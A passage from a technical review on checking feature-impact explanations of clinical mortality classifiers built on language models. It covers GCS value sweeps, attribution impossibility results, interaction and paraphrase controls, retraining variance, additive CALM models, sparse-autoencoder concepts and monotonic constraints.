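Subtracting the value at GCS 15 from the value at GCS 8 gives the leave-one-out score of "GCS 8" with a fully alert patient as the reference. The score is +1.1 for Patient A. With the rising curve, it is −0.4 for Patient B, so the classifier responds in opposite directions in the two patients. With the falling curve, a higher GCS lowers the risk in both patients, so the −0.4 on Patient B's chart must come from how the method calculated it, most likely from the reference group or from correlated entries.

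A perfectly flat curve suggests that the software cut the GCS from a long note before it reached the classifier. If so, moving the GCS line to the top of the note will change the curve. A nearly flat curve more often means that the note repeats the information somewhere the developer missed. Truncation can also distort a sweep when the GCS is within the classifier's length limit. A longer replacement pushes words at the end of the note over the limit, and the prediction then reflects their loss as well.

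A sudden jump between 9 and 10 suggests a problem with how the model splits numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. Splitting by digit makes "9" one token and "10" two. A model with whole-number tokens has to learn the meaning of each total separately and may learn rare ones badly. A simple check is to write the totals as words ("GCS nine", "GCS ten"). If the jump disappears, the digits probably caused it.

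### Tests of vital signs and numbers

The closest large-scale test to a GCS sweep used vital signs. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 notes of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and kept only the information available at admission. They changed one vital sign at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, and asked eight language models that had not been trained on the task to predict death in hospital. They repeated the test with short templates that listed only the vital signs and basic details such as age.

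| Predictions of death, average of eight models | Full notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Answer switched between death and survival | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Average response increased with severity | 90.6% | 92.2% |

The risk failed to move as expected in about a third of the edits to full notes. The last row looks much better because it averages over patients, which hides individual reversals. For example, Phi4-14B scored 100% on that measure, but its risk estimate moved in the expected direction for only 73.1% of single edits. To explain one patient's reversed sign, an auditor therefore needs that patient's own curve.

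Not all of the unexpected movements were mistakes. Several models barely reacted to edits in full notes, so many of the movements may have been tiny. The severity scale also rates a systolic blood pressure of 125 as worse than one of 95, although many intensive-care doctors would prefer 125. Other movements may have reflected sensible interactions with the rest of the note, which the researchers did not separate out.

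*Vital Trace* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using a narrower test. It changes only clearly abnormal values to recovered ones, for example replacing an oxygen saturation below 92% with 95%, and counts how often the predicted risk falls. A similar check for the GCS would replace 8 with 15 and leave out the totals in between.

Language models can also find a number without using it correctly. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 1,624 questions about vital signs from MIMIC-IV. They wrote the same measurements as structured data, fixed sentences or text styled like real notes. Most models retrieved a requested value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on comparing values or counting abnormal ones. Accuracy fell with the note-style text, and some models fine-tuned on medical data did over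 30% worse than their base models.

These results are a reason to run a sweep, but they don't show how it will turn out. A comparison question might require finding the first time a patient's heart rate passed a threshold in up to 50 records, which is much harder than telling 8 from 9. A fine-tuned classifier also never has to state which number is larger.

### Why a sweep can succeed where a score fails

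A sweep can add information even when the chart already gives the GCS a signed score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from SHAP and integrated gradients can be useless for predicting how a model will respond to a change in a feature.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the reference. It is linear if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

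The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the patient's own, and the reference includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the patient's value and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide whether risk rises or falls with the GCS near the patient's value. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models in which it rises, and specificity is the guaranteed rate for models in which it falls. The theorem states that

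specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the score can guarantee anything better.

This is because the score depends on a reference whose values may be far from the patient's. The table gives the log-odds of death predicted by four invented classifiers that use only the GCS, with a GCS of 15 as the reference.

| Classifier | GCS 7 | GCS 8 | GCS 9 | GCS 15 | Score for "GCS 8" |
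|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| X | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Y | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Z | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

W and X have the same score, but an improvement from 8 to 9 lowers the risk in W and raises it in X. W and Y behave identically from 7 to 9 but have opposite scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for every combination of score and local behaviour, a sufficiently rich class of models contains a model with both.

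The theorem is about guarantees across all such models, so it could in principle depend on a few strange ones. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign is wrong in a very simple family. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the patient's value is 1. If the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1, while the slope at the patient's value is 2a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. The general result for this family is at least 25%. Here too, the share depends heavily on the reference values, and would be only about 1% if they were all 0.85.

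The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. They then tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

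Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly instead. To find out whether a single feature matters, a tester can try n random values within a distance δ of the patient's own. If the smallest change worth detecting is ε and the model's slope is never steeper than L, the test has no false alarms and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a similar test of ten features together needs roughly 20,000. For the GCS alone, the sweep covers all 13 possible totals, so it doesn't need an assumption about the slope. It also takes far fewer runs than a LIME chart with 500 altered copies.

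This theorem is the proof that Sarpong and Commey cite for the claim that no scoring method can have every desirable property, but it is narrower than that. It doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, LIME or plain gradients, which are not both complete and linear. It also leaves several cases open:

- In a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients correctly show the direction of every feature.
- For a very small change in a feature, the gradient is reliable.
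- Real training data may produce models with enough regularity for the scores to be informative, although the experiments give little sign of this.

Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few separate values, which would include the GCS. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to a word such as "sedated", which is only present or absent and so has no neighbouring values. A SHAP value can also still be correct as a share of the difference between the patient and the reference, and a sweep can't provide that share.

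### Exchanging the context

If the sweep shows opposite directions, the next task is to find the entry responsible. Suppose the developer suspects "sedated". The test needs four versions of the same note, with a GCS of 8 or 15 and with or without sedation. Let f be the log-odds of death. The first number in brackets is 1 for "GCS 8" and 0 for "GCS 15", and the second is 1 for "sedated" and 0 for no sedation. The interaction is

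f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

In the invented classifier with the strong interaction, this gives

−2.9 − (−0.8) − (−1.1) + (−2.0) = −3.0

This interaction is strong enough to reverse the sign of the GCS effect. An interaction of −0.5 would only have reduced the effect from +1.2 to +0.7.

The calculation should use log-odds if the charts do. If there were no interaction, the classifier would give "GCS 8, sedated" log-odds of +0.1, and the formula would give 0. In probabilities, the same four predictions are 52%, 31%, 25% and 12%, and the formula gives +8 percentage points instead of 0.

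The exchange should be tested in both directions. For Patients A and B, the obvious candidates are age and diagnosis. If replacing Patient A's bleed with a sedative overdose makes the GCS effect negative, and replacing Patient B's overdose with a bleed makes it positive, the diagnosis accounts for the reversal. If the effect changes sign in only one patient, other entries must be involved. The scan result and drug list must change along with the diagnosis, or the notes will describe implausible patients.

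A developer who does not know which text might be reversing the sign can exchange whole sections first and then narrow the search. Testing many candidates risks false positives, since about one in twenty candidates with no effect will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. Any candidate that passes is therefore worth retesting in other patients' notes.

### Harmless edits and irrelevant text

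Sweeps and exchanges both change a note's wording, and wording alone can change a language model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like clear evidence that gender mattered.

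They then returned to an earlier study of triage questions, which had concluded that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They compared each edit with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for emotional language in the smaller of two Llama models. Repeating the same prompt was not an adequate control. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

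A control edit has to change about as many tokens as the edit being tested. Answers about whether a patient could manage at home changed 6% of the time when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when they altered 60%. A GCS edit changes very few tokens, so suitable controls are equally small, such as replacing "heart rate 96" with "pulse 96". If twenty such edits typically move Patient B's log-odds by 0.3, a GCS effect of −0.4 is hard to distinguish from the effect of rewording. The interaction formula is even noisier because it combines four predictions, so if each varies independently by 0.3, the result varies by 0.6.

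Yang and colleagues note that paraphrasing a clinical text can change its meaning, which would make their comparison too strict. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) addressed this problem by having clinicians judge whether each rewrite changed the correct recommendation. In cases where the clinicians judged that the recommendation had not changed, emotional wording still lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on one triage question from 78.5% to 67.1%.

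Irrelevant facts can also affect predictions. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, created 50 synthetic patients, each with 15 relevant features such as diagnosis and depression score. They then added clinically insignificant features, such as eye color and a liking for chocolate, five at a time, up to 50. Four language models estimated each patient's risk of hospitalisation under four prompts, with five repeats, for 44,000 runs in total. The researchers measured how far the average risk estimate moved from its value with only the relevant features.

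The table gives the p-values for whether this movement grew as the researchers added more irrelevant features.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.954 |

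In the paper's table, the increase is significant for ten of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the usual threshold of 0.05, and for only eight at the paper's own stricter threshold of about 0.004. The abstract nevertheless reports a significant increase across all models and prompts. Movement was highest on average with the logical prompt, which told the model to reason about causes, and lowest with the clinical prompt.

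Panda and colleagues also found that the first five irrelevant features caused the largest single jump. Part of that jump comes from the measure, which is zero by definition at the starting point. Because it uses absolute differences, random variation between runs always adds to it. Rerunning the unchanged profiles would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

The models also listed a weight for each feature. Being bilingual got −0.5 in one answer and having a driving licence got +0.5 in another, but the signs of such weights were not consistent between patients. The paper doesn't count how often the signs reversed, and nobody checked whether the stated weights matched the features' actual effects on the score. The patients were described as lists of features, so the effect in real notes could be larger or smaller.

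A practical way to test a reversed GCS sign is to add a few irrelevant lines, such as a preference for tea, to both notes and repeat the sweep. If these lines change the direction of Patient B's curve, the reversal is too fragile to need a medical explanation.

### Retraining the classifier

During fine-tuning, the random seed sets the order of the training notes and the starting weights of the classification layer, so two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two models can assign the same category to every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found different word rankings for text classifiers that differed only in their initial weights.

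Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined when this happens. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 non-clinical text classifiers with different seeds, then kept only models of similar accuracy and texts on which those models agreed. They scored the words with LRP, which adds no sampling noise, and correlated each model's scores with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1 when every text in one category contained "John" and every text in the other contained "James". When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second category, the correlation for that category fell to around 0.7.

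Low-risk patients may resemble that second category, since their notes often stand out for what they lack. If so, explanations for patients such as B, whose predicted risk is 3.6%, will vary more between retrained classifiers than explanations for patients such as A.

While retraining, the developer should keep the explanation's own seed fixed, or use the sweep, which has no seed, so that any disagreement comes from retraining and not resampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* separated the two on tabular data and found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, and less on datasets with about 45,000. Clinical datasets can be large and still contain few deaths, so their size alone may give false reassurance.

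If the reversal appears in about half of the retrained classifiers, the data probably don't determine the direction, and a medical explanation would be explaining a chance result. If it appears in all ten of them, up to 26% of further retrainings could still lack it, at the 95% confidence level. Either way, the hospital's current classifier keeps its reversed sign until someone replaces it. For a prompted model, which has no training to repeat, the developer can try other wordings of the prompt or another model.

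### Comparing with patients' outcomes

In the last step, the developer applies the interaction formula to real deaths among patients whose notes the classifier didn't train on. The developer groups these patients by GCS and by the context that caused the reversal, with 100 patients per group in this invented example.

| Group | Died | Log-odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| GCS 15, not sedated | 12 | −2.0 |
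| GCS 8, not sedated | 31 | −0.8 |
| GCS 15, sedated | 25 | −1.1 |
| GCS 8, sedated | 5 | −2.9 |

The interaction is again −3.0. Its standard error, the square root of the sum of 1/deaths and 1/survivors over the four groups, is 0.64, so the 95% interval is about −4.3 to −1.8. With a fifth as many patients, the interval would be more than twice as wide. Sedated patients with a GCS of 15 are uncommon, so a single hospital may not have enough of them to show whether the reversal is real. The training data will also contain few such patients, which makes the classifier's predictions for them less trustworthy.

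The groups will differ in more than GCS and sedation. Sedated patients with a GCS of 8 may be younger or have different diagnoses, whereas the sweep held everything else in the note constant. The developer should therefore match the groups on age, diagnosis and severity, or adjust for them in a regression. If the predictions agree with the outcomes, the classifier has learned a pattern in the hospital's records, but that pattern may come from how doctors treat these patients.

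A mismatch between predicted risk and observed mortality is more urgent. If 40 of the 100 sedated patients with a GCS of 8 had died instead of 5, a low GCS would go with higher mortality in sedated patients too. The classifier's predicted risk of 5% for this group would be an eighth of the true rate. The negative score for "GCS 8" would accurately reflect how the classifier treats that value, but the classifier would be dangerously underestimating these patients' risk.

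## Classifiers that make contributions readable by design

An ordinary language model mixes all parts of a note before it makes a prediction, so finding out why the same value raises risk in one patient and lowers it in another takes many reruns. Some researchers have built classifiers that keep the parts separate. Each field's score is then a term in the prediction itself, so readers can see its contribution without a separate explanation method.

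### One score for each field

Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, call their design CALM. Its input is a record already split into fields, such as the sections of an admission note or a list of questions and answers. CALM makes a prediction in four steps:

1. The language model processes each field alone, with no access to the rest of the record, and turns it into a vector.
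2. A small output layer specific to that field turns the vector into one number for death and one for survival.
3. The classifier averages these numbers over all M fields and adds a constant.
4. It converts the result into probabilities.

For two outcomes, this comes to

log-odds of death = b + (1/M) × [s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s_M(x_M)]

Here xᵢ is the text in field i, sᵢ(xᵢ) is that field's number for death minus its number for survival, and b is a constant. The score sᵢ depends only on the text in field i. If the field for level of consciousness contains only "GCS 8" for both Patient A and Patient B, that field's score is the same for both, whatever their ages and diagnoses, so it can't raise the predicted risk of death for one and lower it for the other.

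The additive form also removes the disagreement between leave-one-out and Shapley values. The two methods differ in how they count interactions between features, and CALM has no interactions between fields, so both methods give each field the same score when they use the same reference.

The guarantee covers only identical text in the same field. "GCS 8" and "GCS 8, sedated" are different texts, so adding "sedated" can still reverse the effect of the GCS on the language model's score for that field. CALM also gave different scores to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. An admission note has only eight sections, some of them long, so two patients will rarely have the same text in the main ones. A section's score also doesn't show which of its words produced it.

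Short fields make the guarantee more useful, and *ClinStructor* (Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) describes a way to create them. A language model proposes 20 questions for each of 1,000 admission notes, such as how old the patient is. Software groups the duplicates and keeps the 50 questions with the highest total importance ratings from the language model. The language model then answers all 50 from each patient's note, with "N/A" if the note lacks the information. CALM's questions cover level of consciousness, neurological deficits and the reason for intubation, but not the GCS itself. A GCS of 8 therefore affects the prediction only if the language model includes it in one of its answers.

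CALM's charts show sᵢ before it is divided by M, so the bars exaggerate each field's effect. With 50 fields, a score of +2 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, which raises a risk of 10% to 10.4%.

### The price in accuracy

Karthikeyan K and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores close to the death rate, which was 0.104 in the MIMIC-III test data (1,020 deaths among 9,773 patients). The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The question-and-answer records come from the same admission notes.

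| Classifier | Admission notes, 8 sections | 50 questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.467 |
| CALM | 0.496 | 0.451 |
| CALM with pairwise terms, best setting | 0.504 | – |
| CALM trained to imitate the fine-tuned model, best setting | 0.517 | – |

The additive form lowered the result by 0.036 on the sections and 0.016 on the answers. Replacing the notes with 50 answers lowered the result of ordinary fine-tuning by more, 0.065. For a developer who wants both short fields and fixed signs, the result falls from 0.532 to 0.451.

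The additive form lowered performance by about 0.03 on the sections and 0.02 on the answers, averaged over seven language models. On discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, CALM did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning with all four models tested. Those differences could easily be due to chance, because they were at most 0.011 and the test set had only 261 deaths.

The pairwise version, CALM², lets context back in where a reader can see it. It combines the single-field outputs with an output for every pair of fields:

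output = (1 − β) × (average over single fields) + β × (average over pairs)

β sets the weight of the pairs. Each pair's output depends only on the vectors of its two fields. A chart could show one bar for the GCS, one for sedation and one for the two together, so the interaction would have its own sign instead of changing the sign of the GCS bar. The number of bars is a drawback, since eight sections form 28 pairs and 50 answers form 1,225. The formula also cannot represent an effect that requires three fields at once.

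Across five language models, CALM² beat plain CALM in 10 of 20 combinations of model and setting, although Karthikeyan K and colleagues conclude that it outperforms CALM. The 0.504 for Qwen3-8B was the best of four settings, two of which did worse than plain CALM.

Imitation helped more reliably, improving the result in 14 of 15 combinations. Here, CALM learns from the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities as well as from the patients' actual outcomes. It still has no interactions between sections, yet it reached 0.517, so more than half of the original 0.036 gap seems to have come from how CALM was trained. Interactions between sections may matter little here because each long section already contains much of the relevant context.

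### Stable signs that look wrong

For one patient in the question-and-answer data, "neurologic deficits" and substance use lowered the predicted risk of death, while a history of cancer and drugs that suppress the immune system raised it. A doctor would normally expect neurologic deficits to be a bad sign.

The simplest explanation is that "neurologic deficits" names a field, not a finding. The field records any deficits found on examination, so if the entry was "none", a negative score makes sense.

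The score's zero point is another possible cause, because CALM's formula doesn't specify it. If a developer adds 1 to every score in one of 50 fields and subtracts 0.02 from the constant b, every prediction stays the same, but a score of −0.5 in that field becomes +0.5. The sign therefore means little until the developer chooses a reference, such as the score for "none" or the field's average over the cohort. This choice doesn't affect the difference between the scores of two answers in the same field.

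The zero point can also distort rankings. Karthikeyan K and colleagues rank fields by mean absolute score, which places the allergies section among the two most influential parts of the admission note. A section that gives almost every patient the same large score would rank high without helping to distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

The negative score could also reflect a real pattern in the records. Staff can test strength and speech in detail only if a patient is awake enough to cooperate, so a specific list of deficits might be more common in patients who are less sick.

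CALM makes these explanations easier to check, because one chart of the common answers in a field applies to every patient. In the published charts, "Unresponsive" carries more risk than "Awake and alert", as a doctor would expect. But abdominal pain as the reason for admission carries more risk than vomiting blood or seizures. A doctor can question that ordering once, before the hospital uses the classifier, instead of finding it patient by patient.

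Even when a classifier is easy to read and the sign of a contribution is stable, the size of that contribution depends on which other features the classifier includes. *Prognostic Value of the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale for Mortality and Admission* fitted additive models to tabular data from 9,435 older emergency patients. Compared with a Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score of 15, a score of 3 to 8 multiplied the odds of death in hospital by 12.9. When the researchers added a score for sedation and agitation, that figure fell to 3.6. In log-odds, the GCS contribution halved from 2.6 to 1.3, although the two models had nearly the same AUROC (0.855 and 0.858).

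### Concepts inside ClinicalBERT

Mu and Chen keep an ordinary encoder, which lets the words of a note interact freely, and try to make the units of the explanation easier to read. The individual numbers in a model's internal vectors are poor units because each one mixes unrelated clinical concepts, as *Glyph* (2026) explains.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately from only those few, which encourages each direction to represent a single concept, such as palliative care. Mu and Chen trained theirs on 200,000 MIMIC notes. The standard version has 8,192 directions and uses 64 for each token.

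The directions have no names at first, so Mu and Chen used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to describe the concept behind each one and classify whether it was related to mortality, based on the ten passages that activated the direction most strongly. They ran this three times and marked a direction for suppression only if all three runs classed it as an artefact of formatting or name removal, unrelated to mortality. The marked directions represented features such as line breaks, semicolons in lists and date placeholders.

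During fine-tuning, the method subtracts these artefacts from each token's vector:

corrected vector = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here h is the original vector, dⱼ is the direction of artefact j, and zⱼ is how strongly that artefact is active. The rest of the vector is unchanged, including anything the dictionary doesn't capture.

The impact score of each remaining concept is its activation times the rate at which the log-odds change along its direction, summed over the note. This is gradient × input with concepts in place of words, and it approximates the effect of removing the concept. In 30 notes, it ranked concepts almost exactly as actual removal did (rank correlation 0.976), but the scores were off in size by 38% on average.

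The table shows results for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, with the standard dictionary applied near the top of each encoder. The Clinical-Longformer encoder accepts up to 4,096 tokens.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | Artefact concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, AUROC | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, precision-recall area | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
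| Clinical-Longformer, AUROC | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, precision-recall area | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

The improvements in AUROC over ordinary fine-tuning are statistically significant for both encoders (p = 0.0002 and p = 0.009). Precision-recall area also improved, but none of the paper's eight comparisons on that measure is statistically significant. With ClinicalBERT, deleting the artefacts from the text worked almost as well as suppressing the concepts. All runs used one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after retraining.

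An ablation gives better evidence that the labels mean something. Mu and Chen found that blocking artefact concepts in ClinicalBERT improved performance, while blocking the same number of mortality-related concepts made it worse.

The labels can still be wrong in individual cases. One suppressed concept responds to ticked boxes, as in "( x ) yes - no", where the tick is formatting but also records the answer to a question. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artefact features may carry valid clinical information and recommend that experts review the suppressed set.

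They also report each concept's average signed score over the notes in which it is active. Independent walking averages between −0.19 and −0.29, depending on the dictionary, and palliative care averages +0.18. The paper's main list of concepts that push predictions towards death includes acute kidney failure, at +0.02. The "soft" abdomen, a normal finding, averages +0.21 but appears only in the appendix, along with a concept for clinical improvement at +0.09.

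These averages can hide differences between patients. Suppose a concept for reduced consciousness scores +0.6 in 60% of patients and −0.6 in the other 40%. Its average is +0.12, the same as for a concept that scores +0.12 in everyone. This can happen because the rate of change depends on the rest of the note. Reporting the share of patients with each sign would reveal such reversals.

The dictionary might also replace a concept whose sign reverses with two narrower concepts. *Glyph* notes that standard sparse autoencoders tend to find fine-grained features and miss broader ones. A dictionary could therefore contain one direction for coma after a bleed and another for coma after an overdose. If each had a stable sign, the chart would be much easier to understand than one with a single coma concept whose sign changes between patients.

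### Forcing risk to rise as the GCS falls

A developer who distrusts reversed signs can prevent them with a monotonic constraint. With this constraint on the GCS, the predicted risk can never fall when the GCS falls and the rest of the record stays the same. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* applies it to a points score for organ failure, so points for the GCS can't decrease as consciousness gets worse. Common software for boosted trees can enforce monotonic constraints during training. These constraints require an ordered input, so a text classifier would need the GCS as a separate number. The studies described here all used tabular data.

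The direction is right on average, since lower GCS scores go with higher mortality. In *Ambulance patients with altered level of consciousness*, a Danish study, 30-day mortality was 10% for patients with a first GCS of 14, 21% for 9 to 13, 32% for 4 to 8 and 60% for 3.

Constraints also seem to do little harm to accuracy. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival in 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer. They surveyed five clinicians and constrained nine features, including cancer stage. The AUROC was 0.77 with and without the constraints, although the same features affected the two models' predictions quite differently.

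Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied bladder cancer recurrence in 435 trial patients. The cancer returned in 45% of those with the earliest tumour stage but only 28% of those with the next stage, probably because sicker patients got more intensive treatment. When the researchers raised each patient's stage by one level, an unconstrained model lowered the predicted risk 74% of the time. Constraints on seven features eliminated these reversals and hardly changed the AUROC, which went from 0.718 to 0.723.

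However, stage dropped to 17th of 18 features in importance, and the constrained model relied on other features instead of learning that a higher stage is dangerous. Abbas and colleagues say the constraint "silences" such features. If the records link a low GCS to lower risk in some group of patients, a constraint would probably make the classifier ignore the GCS in that group.

A constraint still lets the size of the GCS effect vary, whereas CALM does not allow one field to change the effect of another. The table shows how much "GCS 8" changes the log-odds compared with "GCS 15" when each classifier fits the four predictions as closely as it can. It uses the two-entry example with the interaction of −1.5 and assumes that all four notes are equally common.

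| Classifier | Unsedated patient | Sedated patient |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Risk can't fall as the GCS falls | +1.2 | 0 |
| Additive | +0.45 | +0.45 |

If the reversal in sedated patients is real, the constraint erases it but leaves unsedated patients alone. The additive classifier gets both groups wrong.

A constraint doesn't guarantee a stable sign on a SHAP chart either. Suppose the reference group contains one patient with a GCS of 3 and one with a GCS of 15. The table gives the log-odds of death for two patients, with the rest of each record fixed.

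| | GCS 3 | GCS 8 | GCS 15 | Score for "GCS 8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Second patient | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Risk rises as the GCS falls in both patients, but the score compares a GCS of 8 with the average of the two reference values. In the constrained bladder cancer model, SHAP values for age still went against the expected direction 10.8% of the time. Using a GCS of 15 as the reference solves the problem, because a constrained model never predicts a lower risk at 8 than at 15.

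Some of the context effects that a constraint would erase are real. In the pooled trauma registries, for example, patients with V2 and M5 died more often if their eyes were open than if they stayed shut. A constraint on the total or on eye opening would prevent the classifier from learning that difference.

Sedation is a more common problem. In *Possible detrimental effects of postponed intubation during interhospital transfer*, a study of patients with severe brain injuries, 97% of those with a GCS of 3 arrived with a breathing tube, compared with 20% of those with a GCS of 4 to 9. The researchers left patients with a GCS of 3 out of their main analysis because intubated patients are usually sedated. If a record doesn't mention the sedation, a constraint would force the classifier to give a sedated patient with a GCS of 3 at least as high a risk as an otherwise identical patient with a GCS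 of 6. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* suggests not relying on the admission GCS alone to predict death, partly because falsely low scores are common.

Constraints can also hide useful information about treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted unconstrained additive models to tabular intensive-care data. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death was highest at a moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and fell at very high levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply over the same range. The researchers suggest that patients with lower creatinine might also benefit from continuous dialysis. A model whose risk could only rise with creatinine would not have shown the fall in risk at very high levels.

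Whether to force the direction depends on how the prediction will be used. If a hospital wants accurate predictions under its current care, a reversal confirmed in patients' outcomes should stay. If the prediction helps decide who gets treatment, a reversal caused by treatment is dangerous and a constraint is safer. But the constraint doesn't fully correct the predicted risk. In the invented hospital that calls its trauma team only for a GCS of 8 or less, 20% of patients died at 8 and 26% at 9. With equal numbers of patients at each score, a constrained classifier would predict about 23% for both, although 30% of patients with a GCS of 8 would die without the team.

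### Interpretable models or stronger ones explained afterwards

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends interpretable models as the first choice for high-stakes clinical decisions, because explanations computed afterwards may not reliably reflect a model's logic. It also advises against classical interpretable models, such as logistic regression, when the data involve complex interactions. Clinical text has many such interactions, including negation. CALM partly avoids the problem by having the language model handle interactions within a field.

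The best argument for interpretable models is that developers can find errors before any patient is affected. Lengerich and colleagues could see in the model itself that their pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, as the 1990s model had, and associated a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds of death. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* uses a similar additive model on tabular data and points out that developers can inspect each risk curve and remove inappropriate ones.

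In Abbas and colleagues' bladder cancer model, charts of absolute SHAP values hid such errors. The paper argues more broadly that explanations computed afterwards miss them, but the signed SHAP values for tumour stage went in the wrong direction 95% of the time. Anyone who had plotted those values against stage would have noticed.

The main argument against interpretable classifiers is that they may be less accurate. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) reports that the ethicist Alex John London thinks accuracy should come before giving reasons, while others reply that interpretable models can perform just as well. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the same dispute in machine learning more broadly, where critics say the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability rarely occurs in practice.

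For tables, the critics seem to be mostly right. The additive models that Lengerich and colleagues used were about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees. In the bladder cancer data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.723 of the constrained boosted trees. The trade-off is clearer for text. Going from full notes to CALM with short answers lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.532 to 0.451, so some patients would get a worse prediction in return for a clearer chart.

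A readable contribution can faithfully describe a classifier that is wrong about the patient. The additive classifier in the two-entry example gives the sedated patient's "GCS 8" a score of +0.45, although it should lower the risk by 0.3. The classifier can't reverse a value's sign from one patient to another, so its chart shows no reversals, and a doctor would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

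CALM seems the better default for records that already consist of short fields, since it loses little accuracy and one set of charts covers every patient. A stronger classifier is easier to justify for long notes, provided the developer reruns it to check contributions with surprising signs. A hospital could also use both, because training CALM by imitation produces a fine-tuned model and an additive copy of it. If the two give a patient very different risks, an interaction between fields is a likely reason, and varying the GCS across its range in the fine-tuned model's input would show whether the GCS is involved.

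## What clinicians do with feature-impact explanations

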